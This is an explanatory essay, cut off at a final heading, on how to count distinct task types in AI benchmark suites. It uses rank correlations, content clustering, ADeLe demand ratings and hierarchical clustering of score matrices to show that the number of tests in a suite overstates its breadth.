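# Counting distinct task types in AI evaluation suites

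## What a claim of breadth says, and why counting tasks does not support it

An evaluation suite is a set of AI tests whose results a developer or outside evaluator reports together, usually in one table. People use suites to support claims of breadth, meaning claims that a model is good at many kinds of work or behaves safely in many kinds of situations. For such a claim, the number of tests matters less than the number of different kinds of test, and evaluators have no agreed way to count kinds. Some read the tasks and sort them by topic. Others statistically analyze which models pass which tasks, or retrain a model and see which scores change.

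Google's release of Gemini 3 in November 2025 is a typical case. Google DeepMind published a table of twenty benchmarks, from difficult science questions to running a simulated vending-machine business. Gemini 3 Pro came first on all but SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, where it trailed Claude Sonnet 4.5 by one percentage point. In the announcement, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025) concluded from a handful of these scores that the model could solve complex problems "across a vast array of topics".

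Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, starts from the same table in its essay *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The essay describes the nineteen benchmarks as diverse, but finds it odd that models tend to improve on many of them at once when they supposedly measure different things. The table may contain nineteen separate facts, or it may reflect a much smaller number of strengths that each show up in several rows.

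The number of tasks in a suite cannot settle a claim of breadth, because whoever assembles the suite chooses that number. For example, an evaluator can split an arithmetic test into one test about shopping and another about train timetables. This adds a task to the count, but readers learn almost nothing new about the model.

### Items, score matrices and correlation

The smallest unit is the item, a single question, prompt or scenario that yields one scored response. A benchmark is a collection of items, and a suite is a set of benchmarks or tasks. A score matrix is a table with a row for each model, a column for each item (or whole benchmark), and a score in each cell. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Data* calls this a "response matrix" and gives the sizes of dozens of real ones. The matrix for SWE-bench Verified has 134 rows and 500 columns, and the one for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice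 knowledge test, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns.

Real matrices don't fit the definition neatly. LiveCodeBench's matrix, with 72 models and 1,055 programming problems, is only 88.8% full because older models were tested on earlier, shorter problem sets. In tests of agents, a row usually stands for a model plus the software scaffold that lets it search and use tools, so some of the score is due to the scaffold.

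Here is a corner of the Gemini 3 matrix.

| Model | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | LiveCodeBench Pro (contest programming, Elo rating) | MMMLU (questions in many languages) | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.9% | 2,439 | 91.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 88.1% | 2,243 | 91.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 1,775 | 89.5% | 59.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4% | 1,418 | 89.1% | 77.2% |

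The models rank in the same order in the science, programming and multilingual columns, so their order in one column predicts their order in the other two. Redundancy is the degree to which the other tests in a suite predict a test's results in this way. Three more benchmarks in the full table give the same order: Humanity's Last Exam and the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, both without tools, and a long-document test called MRCR at its shorter length. The order is different for software repair.

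Correlation puts a number on such agreement. It runs from 1, when models that do well on one test reliably do well on the other, through 0, when the scores have no such relation, to −1, when the models that do well on one do badly on the other. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models. With $n$ models and no ties, where $d$ is the gap between a model's rank on one test and its rank on the other, the formula is

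$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The four gaps between science questions and contest programming are all zero, so $\rho = 1$. The gaps between science questions and software repair are 2, 0, 1 and 3. Their squares add up to 14, so $\rho = 1 - 84/60 = -0.4$.

The full table is less repetitive than this part of it. Eighteen of the twenty benchmarks rank the four models without a tie. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always comes first, but the other three models appear in five of their six possible orders. So the table contains more than one fact, though four models are far too few to tell how many more. Some of the gaps are also tiny. For example, the top three scores on software repair are within one point of each other.

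With more models, the agreement is clear. In its wider collection of benchmark results, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, so category makes only a small difference. These figures also depend on the model population, meaning the set of models analyzed. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.5 between scores on MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning) across 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, but a correlation of −0.64 in a curated subset of 188 of those models.

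When scores rise and fall together, people naturally suppose that they have a common cause. A teacher who sees good marks in algebra and geometry concludes that the pupil is good at mathematics, an attribute nobody has observed directly. Psychologists call a hidden attribute of this kind a construct, and the quantity they infer from the scores a latent ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is supposed to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions. Concluding that this model reasons well means inferring a hidden property from its performance on those questions. A larger question pool makes the score more precise but does not make that inference any safer.

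Correlations also do not determine how many hidden abilities there are. Suppose two items test one thing, two test another, and scores on all four rise together. Either two separate but related abilities or one general ability plus a narrow ability for each pair would produce this pattern. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the two arrangements can imply exactly the same correlations, in which case the scores alone give no reason to prefer either.

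Readers can easily mistake strong correlation between tests for evidence of breadth. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, observes that "general intelligence" in psychology describes the correlations between abilities and not simply how many there are. "A vast array of topics", by contrast, sounds like a claim about how many. A suite whose test scores are all strongly correlated may be good evidence for a general ability behind those tests, but it provides less separate information than the number of tests suggests.

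### Four meanings of "distinct"

A task type is a group of tasks that an evaluator treats as one kind in a claim of breadth. Two tasks can belong to distinct types in at least four senses.

One sense of breadth is that the tasks cover different subjects. Release tables rely on this sense because it only requires reading the tasks and giving them headings. On its web page for the later Gemini 4 models, Google DeepMind lists eighteen benchmarks for the model called Neon under eight such headings. The headings are fairly loose. For example, the benchmark Agents' Last Exam appears under "Knowledge work" in two tables on that page and under "Computer use" in a third.

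Tasks can also be distinguished by the ability they demand. Someone who speaks French and English and can do addition in one language needs hardly any extra skill to do it in the other. By this measure, addition in French and addition in English are one task with two wordings, though an evaluator sorting by subject heading might file them as two multilingual tasks.

Evaluators can also ignore content and use only the score matrix, counting two tasks as distinct when they rank the models differently. Sha and Zhao found that the fourteen subjects in MMLU-Pro, which include biology and economics, rank models almost identically, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 between subjects and 0.99 between mathematics and physics. BigCodeBench, by contrast, has a single label, practical coding, yet 93% of its task pairs correlate only weakly across models. Some of that variety is noise, because a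 single pass or fail is a crude measurement, but Sha and Zhao still found more independent structure there than in benchmarks with long lists of categories.

In the remaining sense, which concerns causes inside the model, two tasks are distinct if training a model on one does not improve it on the other. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. Logic and mathematics look like different types on a logic test, where training on logic puzzles raised accuracy from 21% to 97.7% and training on mathematics raised it only to 30.3%. They look much less distinct on a mathematics test, where logic training raised the score by 24 points and mathematics training raised it by 26.

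So whether the two are distinct seems to depend on which one the model is trained on. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's original training already included a lot of mathematics, and that almost any further training helps the model use it. If they are right, the gain in mathematics is weak evidence that the two tests share a skill. The result comes from one model of modest size, and another might behave differently.

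These four senses often conflict. Subject labels and model ordering conflict even when the label is a serious one. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares model rankings across 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, a set of questions about social bias. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ correlate more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. A suite that uses BBQ accuracy as its bias test may therefore be counting reasoning twice.

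*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the general problem. If MATH scores correlate as strongly with scores on a geography quiz as with scores on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark, then there are no good grounds for calling either mathematics benchmark a measure of mathematics in particular.

Grouping tasks by ability can also give a different result from grouping them by cause, even in the addition example. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 open models the same additions and subtractions in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. They also located the units in each model that contributed most to its answers, separately for digits and each language.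 Of the units that mattered for digits or for English words, only about 15% on average mattered for both. For digits and Italian words, the share was about 7%.

This is one skill for a person who knows the languages, but much less clearly so for these models. All 13 were base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) of at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest current systems may not have this gap. Still, an evaluator who merges two tasks because a human would find them equivalent is assuming they are also equivalent for the model, which can be wrong.

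The difference between skills that rank models in the same order and skills that improve each other matters most for claims of breadth. Suppose every developer pays for training data in both contest mathematics and customer service. Developers with more money and better methods will lead on both, so models will rank in the same order on both even if no improvement in one skill has ever helped the other.

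Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds, but the forecasts for a task outside the suite differ. A model with high scores should do reasonably well on a new kind of task in the deep world, while in the contingent world it may fail badly at anything its developer did not train for.

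Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent reading, partly because of a faint second pattern in its data that separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, though it regards that evidence as weak. The Gemini 3 table gives a small example of how misleading the order of models can be. The vending-machine simulation and MathArena Apex, a set of very hard contest problems, rank the four models identically, while the AIME, also a mathematics contest, ranks them differently. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that running a vending machine is closer to contest mathematics than the AIME is. Three of the four models solved less than 2% of the Apex problems, so their order there may be little more than luck.

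### A suite of twenty tasks

An invented suite of twenty tasks makes it easier to compare methods of counting. Eighteen are word problems that test the same arithmetic skill in different settings, such as a bakery, a bank and a building site. The nineteenth task is reading old handwriting and the twentieth is finding a good move in chess, which are skills unrelated to the arithmetic and to each other. Once one word problem is in the suite, the other seventeen are clones, meaning tasks that add no new information because another task already tests the same skill.

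Real suites contain milder versions of this. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) examines a suite of twelve benchmarks, two of which test pointing at things in images and one of which tests spatial reasoning from video. An equal-weight average therefore counts pointing twice as heavily as video spatial reasoning, even if nobody decided that it matters twice as much.

We know from the start how many skills the invented suite has, which is never true of a real suite. Even so, different methods will give different counts for the invented suite.

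How much a miscount matters depends on the claim. A claim about average capability can be true despite a weak spot, so a model that solves every word problem but cannot read old handwriting may still be capable on the whole. But a claim of safety across all types of hazard is false if the model handles even one type badly. A long list of passed tests does little to rule out such a type when the tests cover only risks that their designers had defined in advance. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found this limitation in 81% of the 210 safety benchmarks it reviewed.

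## Sorting tasks by their content and by the abilities they demand

### Labels and wording

The quickest way to count task types is to count the labels that a suite's designers gave its items, but many suites have several layers of labels. For example, ADeLe is a collection of about 16,000 text questions that researchers at Cambridge, Princeton and Microsoft assembled from published tests. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* web page lists 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, which come from nine larger collections. An evaluator could therefore count nine, 20 or 63 task types. The largest figure is the least convincing because it includes each of the fourteen MMLU-Pro subjects and seven branches of olympiad mathematics as a separate type.

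Safety benchmarks have their own lists of harm categories, with 14 in BeaverTails and 12 in AILuminate. Designers choose these categories to cover the harms that worry them, so the number of categories is not evidence of how many separate skills a model needs.

An evaluator who distrusts the labels can let an algorithm group the items by their text. An embedding model, a small language model, turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Another algorithm reduces each list to two numbers, so that every item becomes a point on a flat map. The usual grouping method, k-means, then starts with $k$ centers, a number the analyst has to choose. It assigns each point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

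The silhouette score measures how well separated the resulting clusters are. For one item, let $a$ be its average distance to the other items in its own cluster, and $b$ its average distance to the items in the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

A score near 1 means the item is close to its own cluster and far from the others, and 0 means it lies on the border between two clusters. A negative score means it is closer to another cluster than to its own. Analysts report the average over all items.

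In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to prompts from five open safety benchmarks. They found six clusters with an average silhouette of 0.472. An item scores roughly that when it is twice as far from the next cluster as from its own. The themes included hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning. The benchmarks covered them unevenly, with GretelAI concentrating on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm.

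I would be wary of the number six.

The elbow method, which looks for the point where extra clusters stop making the groups much tighter, gave five clusters. Bennion and colleagues chose six, partly because an existing list of harms had led them to expect more categories. They also tried several combinations of embedding model, map and distance measure, and kept one with a high silhouette score. Prompt length may also affect the clusters. The median prompt has more than 700 characters in GretelAI and WildGuardMix, but between 55 and 136 in the other three benchmarks. GretelAI and WildGuardMix also have the most distinctive themes, so some of the separation may come from how their designers write.

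Even a perfect silhouette score would only show that the prompts differ in wording and topic. The procedure never uses a tested model's answers, so its result would be the same whichever model was tested. In the invented suite of twenty tasks, the eighteen word problems could easily split into clusters about food, money and construction, although they all need the same arithmetic. Similarly, a model might refuse the safety prompts about weapons and those about hate speech out of a single habit of refusing anything that sounds dangerous. The procedure could also group prompts that demand different abilities. "Is 391 an odd number?" and "Is 391 a prime number?" are nearly the same sentence, but a child who can answer one may not know how to answer the other.

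### Abilities borrowed from human psychology

Psychologists have spent more than a century sorting mental tests by the abilities they require, and AI evaluators can use the resulting categories. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model arranges human abilities in three levels. A single general factor sits at the top, above broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), visual processing and short-term memory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, which has 16 broad abilities and, at the bottom level, more than 80 narrow ones. Psychologists built the model mainly through factor analysis, a statistical method they use to find tests on which the same people tend to do well and infer a shared ability behind them.

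*AI Evaluation* pointed out as early as 2014 that the broad abilities in this map roughly match the subfields in an AI textbook, such as reasoning, learning and perception. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues turned the map into a scorecard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The scorecard has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and leaves out physical skills such as movement and touch. It specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and anyone can do the assessment by hand.

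| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

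In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only these two models, so newer systems have no official score.

A list that comes from outside AI has an advantage because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, nobody can narrow the ten domains after seeing a weak result without openly revising the definition. The paper adds that breadth here means coverage of the domains, so a model can get a high score without having to cope with new conditions.

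The number ten also depends on how abilities are divided. McGrew's list treats the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as one ability and has two separate abilities for speed. *A Definition of AGI*, which McGrew co-wrote, splits the memory ability in two and has a single category for speed. Under equal weights, the split gives long-term memory 20% of the total instead of 10%. The ten abilities also overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues partly attribute GPT-4's lost points in reading and writing to its imprecise working memory, so one weakness can lower a model's score on two abilities.

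The bigger assumption is that abilities which separate people also separate models. Factor analysis can only find an ability if the test-takers differ in it. People vary in long-term memory storage, for example, which is why psychologists test it, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. The ADeLe Team, who built the question collection described above, point out that the method will miss any ability that nearly all models of a generation have, or that nearly all of them lack. Human abilities also have a stable structure, but developers replace their models every few months, and factor studies of models have so far disagreed about how many abilities there are.

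Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) tested the assumption more directly in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* by giving people and ten models the same kinds of psychological test. In their spatial working memory test, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that has not yet held it. Without a record of their moves, people have to remember which boxes they have tried. The eleven participants scored 0.88 on the hard image version without a record, and their average across versions rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they had one. The models always had the full record, yet several scored near zero on the hard image version. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added a text description to the image, although the text gave no new information about the state of the game.

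So people mostly struggled to hold the information, while models struggled to work with information they already had. Switching between text and images made a large difference to models but no significant difference to people on this test. An evaluator who labels both versions "working memory" would merge two tasks that are quite different for a model. The human sample is small, and giving models a record of their moves changes the test, but the result fits what de Varda and colleagues found for addition in digits and in words.

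The map of human abilities is still a good checklist. It led Hendrycks and colleagues to test long-term memory, which a table of academic benchmarks can easily leave out. But scores of zero and ten in two of its categories do not establish that the categories are the right ones for machines.

### Rating what each item demands

In the ADeLe preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) argue that some human categories, including working memory and processing speed, are not very informative about AI systems. They wanted categories that could apply to people, animals and machines. In the version that *Nature* published in April 2026, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) count two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably need a high level of one but not of the other. This definition does not depend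 on whether the two abilities correlate in any actual group of people or models.

The final set has 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modeling other minds, and five are for fields of knowledge. The other two are for features that make an item harder without requiring another ability: atypicality (how unusual the item is) and volume (how long a competent person would need). For example, ten easy sums in one question are harder to get entirely right than a single sum, but they require no more skill with numbers. A nineteenth measure, which is not a demand, records how hard the answer is to guess.

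Each scale runs from 0, when the item does not need the ability, to 5+. As a rule of thumb, one person in $10^{l-1}$ can solve an item at level $l$, so nearly everyone can solve an item at level 1, one person in 100 at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. On the knowledge scales, the levels roughly follow the stages of education from elementary school to graduate school.

An item's ratings make up its demand profile. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has a 2 for quantitative reasoning, a 1 for logical reasoning and a 0 for conceptualization and abstraction. In the Sally–Anne task, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to predict where Sally will look for it. This task might have a 4 for modeling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning.

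GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated the items using a written rubric for each scale, with three sample items per level. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 50 items per scale, with three people on each item, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is generally considered good. That is encouraging, though raters who had no part in the project might read the rubrics differently.

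To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues run the model on all the items and sort its results by demand level. At each level, they keep only the items that have no higher rating on any other scale, so that a failure is less likely to come from some other demand. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates. In its basic form, this is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{k(d-a)}},$$

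where $d$ is the demand level, $k$ sets how steeply success falls, and $a$ is the model's ability. When $d=a$ the probability is one half, so a model's ability is the level at which it solves about half the items. Doing this for all 18 scales gives the model's ability profile.

For example, Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and solved 62% of the items used to estimate it. If an evaluator repeated the hardest of those items 500 times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability estimate would stay at 4.3. The estimate also would not change if another developer released a better model, because the calculation uses only one model's results.

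The main test of the method is whether the ratings predict success on new items. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the item ratings and that model's past results. They measured its quality by AUROC, the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen success as more likely than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average was 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks not used in training, and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. A much larger predictor, a language model trained on the text of the questions, did about as well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* summary reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, not the share of correct predictions.

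These are good results, and the figure for new benchmarks is the most relevant to claims of breadth. They are weaker evidence that 18 is the right number of abilities. Zhou and colleagues' scales predicted better than the two other classifications they tested, including Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals. But the ADeLe Team has written that the initial taxonomy matters little as long as researchers build predictive models on it and select the dimensions that prove relevant. If that is right, many different lists could predict well. Some of the predictive power also comes from atypicality, volume and guessability, which are not abilities.

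### Benchmarks that demand something other than advertised

Demand profiles also let researchers compare a benchmark's contents with its description. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its items have an average demand of at least 2 on that scale and a standard deviation of at least 1, so that they cover a range of levels. They call it specific if its average demand is below 2 on every scale outside its stated purpose. None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both sensitivity and specificity.

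| Benchmark | Advertised abilities | Abilities that met the sensitivity test |
|---|---|---|
| SciBench (science problems) | Four fields of knowledge; metacognition | Knowledge of applied and natural sciences |
| MedCalcBench (medical calculations) | Formal and natural science knowledge; quantitative reasoning | Attention and scanning |
| TimeQA (questions about time) | Quantitative and logical reasoning | Everyday knowledge |

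Two other benchmarks of reasoning about time, MenatQA and TempReason, show the same pattern as TimeQA. A suite that lists one of them under reasoning and another test under everyday knowledge may therefore be less varied than its headings suggest.

Conversely, benchmarks under the same heading can make different demands. People use GSM8K, GPQA and OlymMATH, an olympiad mathematics test, as tests of reasoning, but a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. OlymMATH's hard items need much more reasoning than GSM8K's, while GPQA also needs a lot of scientific knowledge. Labeling all three "reasoning" makes the model look inconsistent, though these differences explain its scores fairly easily.

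However, a benchmark can fail the sensitivity test because it covers too narrow a range of difficulty, even if its items do require the advertised ability. For example, if every item had a demand of exactly 4 for quantitative reasoning, the benchmark would fail for lack of spread, even though a model would need that ability to pass it.

### What content can reveal, and what it cannot

All of these methods for sorting items work before anyone has tested a model, so they are useful while a suite is still being built. In the preprint, Zhou and colleagues found that most of the benchmarks they rated required no modeling of other minds and no spatial reasoning. Analyzing scores could not have revealed this, because scores exist only for tests that someone has written. ADeLe itself has a gap in safety, since it rates capabilities and has no scales for a model's values or propensities, though its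 creators invite others to add them.

Ratings can also help evaluators find likely clones. The eighteen word problems in the invented suite would have nearly identical demand profiles, despite their different settings. The ADeLe researchers made a smaller version of their collection mostly by removing items with redundant profiles and got consistent results from it. *Scales++* (2025) uses ratings on 16 of the dimensions to choose smaller sets of test items.

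The ratings describe what a task seems to require, but a model may solve it in some other way. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a follow-up that covers 21 models, describes a question that asks for the distance between two obscure villages and supplies documents from which a careful reader could calculate it. The question appears to need attention, geometry and arithmetic, but a model that already knew the distance would need none of them. The follow-up also describes a problem with models whose abilities are uneven. Suppose a model that is excellent at formal science but very weak at natural science fails an item that demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science. The method counts this as a failure in formal science, although the model lacked the natural science knowledge.

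Evaluators cannot tell from content alone whether two labels correspond to the same skill in a model. ADeLe puts biology and history on different knowledge scales, and they are distinct by its definition because a person can know a great deal about one and nothing about the other. Yet both are subjects in MMLU-Pro, where a model's rank in one subject closely predicts its rank in another.

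## Grouping tasks by which models pass them

Evaluators who sort tasks by scores alone group together tests that rank the models in a similar order. The standard method is hierarchical clustering, which an analyst can apply to a whole suite without reading any of the items.

### From a score matrix to groups

The analyst starts from the score matrix and computes the rank correlation $\rho$ for every pair of tests, using the models that took both. A suite of twelve tests has 66 such pairs. Ranks are convenient because a hard test and an easy one can order the models identically even if their scores never overlap. The analyst can instead standardize the scores. *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks*, a LessWrong forum post that starts from 577 models and 50 benchmarks, replaces each score with its distance from the benchmark's average in standard deviations.

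The analyst then turns each correlation into a distance, usually $1-\rho$. Two tests that rank the models identically are at distance 0, and two unrelated tests are at distance 1. Some analysts use $1-|\rho|$ instead, which also puts two tests at distance 0 when they rank the models in opposite orders. This makes sense for predicting one score from the other, but opposite rankings are a poor reason to say that both tests measure the same skill.

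Each test begins as its own group. The algorithm merges the two closest groups, recalculates the distances, and repeats until only one group is left. Under a common rule called average linkage, the distance between two groups is the average distance between tests over all pairs with one test from each group. The result is a tree that records the distance at which each merge happened. The analyst then cuts the tree at a chosen distance, keeping the merges below it and undoing those above.

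Three benchmarks from *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* serve as a small example. EmbSpatial tests spatial relations from a first-person view, CV-Bench tests judgments such as depth and counting, and ERQA tests reasoning and planning for robots. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench have a correlation of 0.876, so they merge first, at a distance of 0.124. ERQA's correlations with them are 0.729 and 0.725, so it joins them at the average distance, 0.273. The three benchmarks therefore form two groups if the cut is at 0.2 and one group if it is at 0.3.

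Sha and Zhao applied the method to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether models can correctly call outside software functions. They used results from 109 models, with average linkage and the $1-|\rho|$ distance. The leaderboard's twenty categories fell into seven groups.

| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Choosing and combining several functions | 6 |
| Dialogue over several turns | 5 |
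| Simple calls in Python, Java and JavaScript | 3 |
| Web search | 2 |
| Sensitivity to format | 1 |
| Detecting that no function is relevant | 1 |
| Detecting irrelevance, "live" version | 1 |

The three programming languages are the clearest case. Correlations between them reach 0.84, so a model's rank in one predicts its rank in the others well, and an evaluator who counted them as three skills would be counting roughly one skill three times. The total of seven groups is less certain. The groups add up to nineteen categories, which leaves one unaccounted for, and Sha and Zhao don't give the distance at which they cut the tree, so readers can't tell how easily a different cutoff would have produced six or nine groups.

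Sha and Zhao found an even closer pair on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, yet their rank correlation across 4,576 models is 0.96. It stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subgroups they checked, grouped by model family, size and openness. They conclude that a leaderboard could drop one of the two without losing information. This is reasonable if the leaderboard is meant to rank models like these, but someone who wants to know whether a model has learned economics still needs the economics questions. The correlation was also lowest among the largest models, so the two tests may be less interchangeable for stronger systems.

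### The choice of models

The model population affects any such correlation, including Epoch AI's medians of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them (0.73 overall). (One paragraph on Epoch AI's page has the first two figures the wrong way round, and the page gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17. The summary on the same page and a separate post, Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated*, agree on the order given here, and the post gives 15 benchmarks.)

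Some of these correlations are based on only five models. With that few, two unrelated tests would still show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. Epoch AI also warns that a wide range of release dates can raise these correlations. Its results for METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other tests.

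The models' ability affects the grouping, as well as their age. *Redundancy Principles for MLLMs Benchmarks* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined tests for models that handle both images and text, looking for redundancy between the skills listed within one benchmark, between its individual items, and between benchmarks in the same field. For skills, Zhang and colleagues compared the 50 best and 50 worst models on a benchmark called MMBench. Most pairs of skills had correlations above 0.6 among the worst models, and the correlations were clearly lower among the best. They think weak models improve at everything together as their basic abilities develop, while strong models have the basics and differ in more specialized ways. The weak models may also simply have differed more in overall ability, which would raise the correlations too. Either way, an evaluator who includes many weak models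 will find fewer task types.

An evaluator can also try to remove general ability before comparing tests. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* measured the general ability of its 51 models with nine general language and vision tests unrelated to robots. For each of the twelve physical benchmarks, it subtracted the part of the score that general ability predicted, then correlated what was left. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.487 to 0.250.

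| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation | After removing general ability |
|---|---|---|
| EmbSpatial and CV-Bench | 0.876 | 0.784 |
| Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench (both pointing) | 0.860 | 0.801 |
| ERQA and EmbSpatial | 0.729 | 0.197 |

The first two pairs still look like duplicates after the adjustment. ERQA and EmbSpatial mostly agreed because better models did better on both. A correlation of 0.73 would pass many thresholds for calling two tests redundant, so the adjustment can change which tests end up in the same group. The adjustment depends on the general tests being a fair measure of general ability, and many of the 51 models lacked scores on some of them. But the results for these three pairs were similar or sharper among the 32 models with at least four general scores.

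### Selecting tests and predicting scores

Clustering puts every test in a group, but an evaluator with a limited budget may prefer a short list of dissimilar tests, which greedy selection provides. It starts with the test that has the lowest average correlation with the others, ignoring signs. At each step, it adds the remaining test whose highest correlation with any test already on the list is lowest. It stops when every remaining test is too similar to one on the list.

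Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, applied this to 54 benchmarks for AI agents, in areas including software repair, finance, law and biology. With a threshold of 0.7, the procedure selected twelve benchmarks. The thirteenth candidate, SWE-bench Verified, had a correlation of 0.70 with one already chosen. Shi and colleagues suggest that about twelve well-chosen benchmarks capture most of the independent information in the suite.

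Each correlation behind this result comes from 16 rows of the score matrix, two for each of eight models. Shi and colleagues ran every model with two harnesses (also called scaffolds) and found that the choice of model affected scores about five times as much as the choice of harness, so the two rows for one model are far from independent. The effective sample size is closer to eight than to 16, which is very small for estimating 1,431 correlations.

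*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) examines, among other methods, one that picks the benchmarks that best represent all the others. After ten picks, the average similarity between a benchmark and its nearest representative was 0.97 in a matrix of MMLU results and 0.82 in a merged collection, where 1 means a perfect substitute. Forecasts of how well the chosen benchmarks would predict the rest were accurate when the score matrix was nearly full, but too optimistic when many scores were missing, as they usually are in public data.

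Pairwise comparisons can miss a test that no single other test matches but several together can predict. Leave-one-out prediction deals with this. The analyst takes one benchmark, hides one model's score on it, and uses the remaining models to fit a formula that predicts that benchmark from all the others. The formula then predicts the hidden score. After doing this for every model in turn, the analyst computes

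$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\text{actual}-\text{predicted})^2}{\sum (\text{actual}-\text{average})^2}.$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means that the other tests predict the benchmark perfectly, and 0 means they do no better than guessing the average.

*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* reports values of 0.73 and 0.72 for the pointing benchmarks Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, and a median of about 0.47 across the suite. RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, had the lowest value, 0.32. The audit attributes this to distinct information in RealWorldQA but acknowledges that noise could also explain it.

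RealWorldQA is the least redundant test in the suite by the eleven-predictor formula, but one of the more redundant by pairwise correlation. The pairwise results are a reason to doubt the formula, because RealWorldQA has a rank correlation of 0.758 with ERQA, and a single predictor that good would ordinarily explain more than half of the variation. A formula with eleven predictors and only 42 models can easily fit chance patterns in the data, and then predict a new model's score worse than a simpler formula would.

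### Thresholds, saturation and noise

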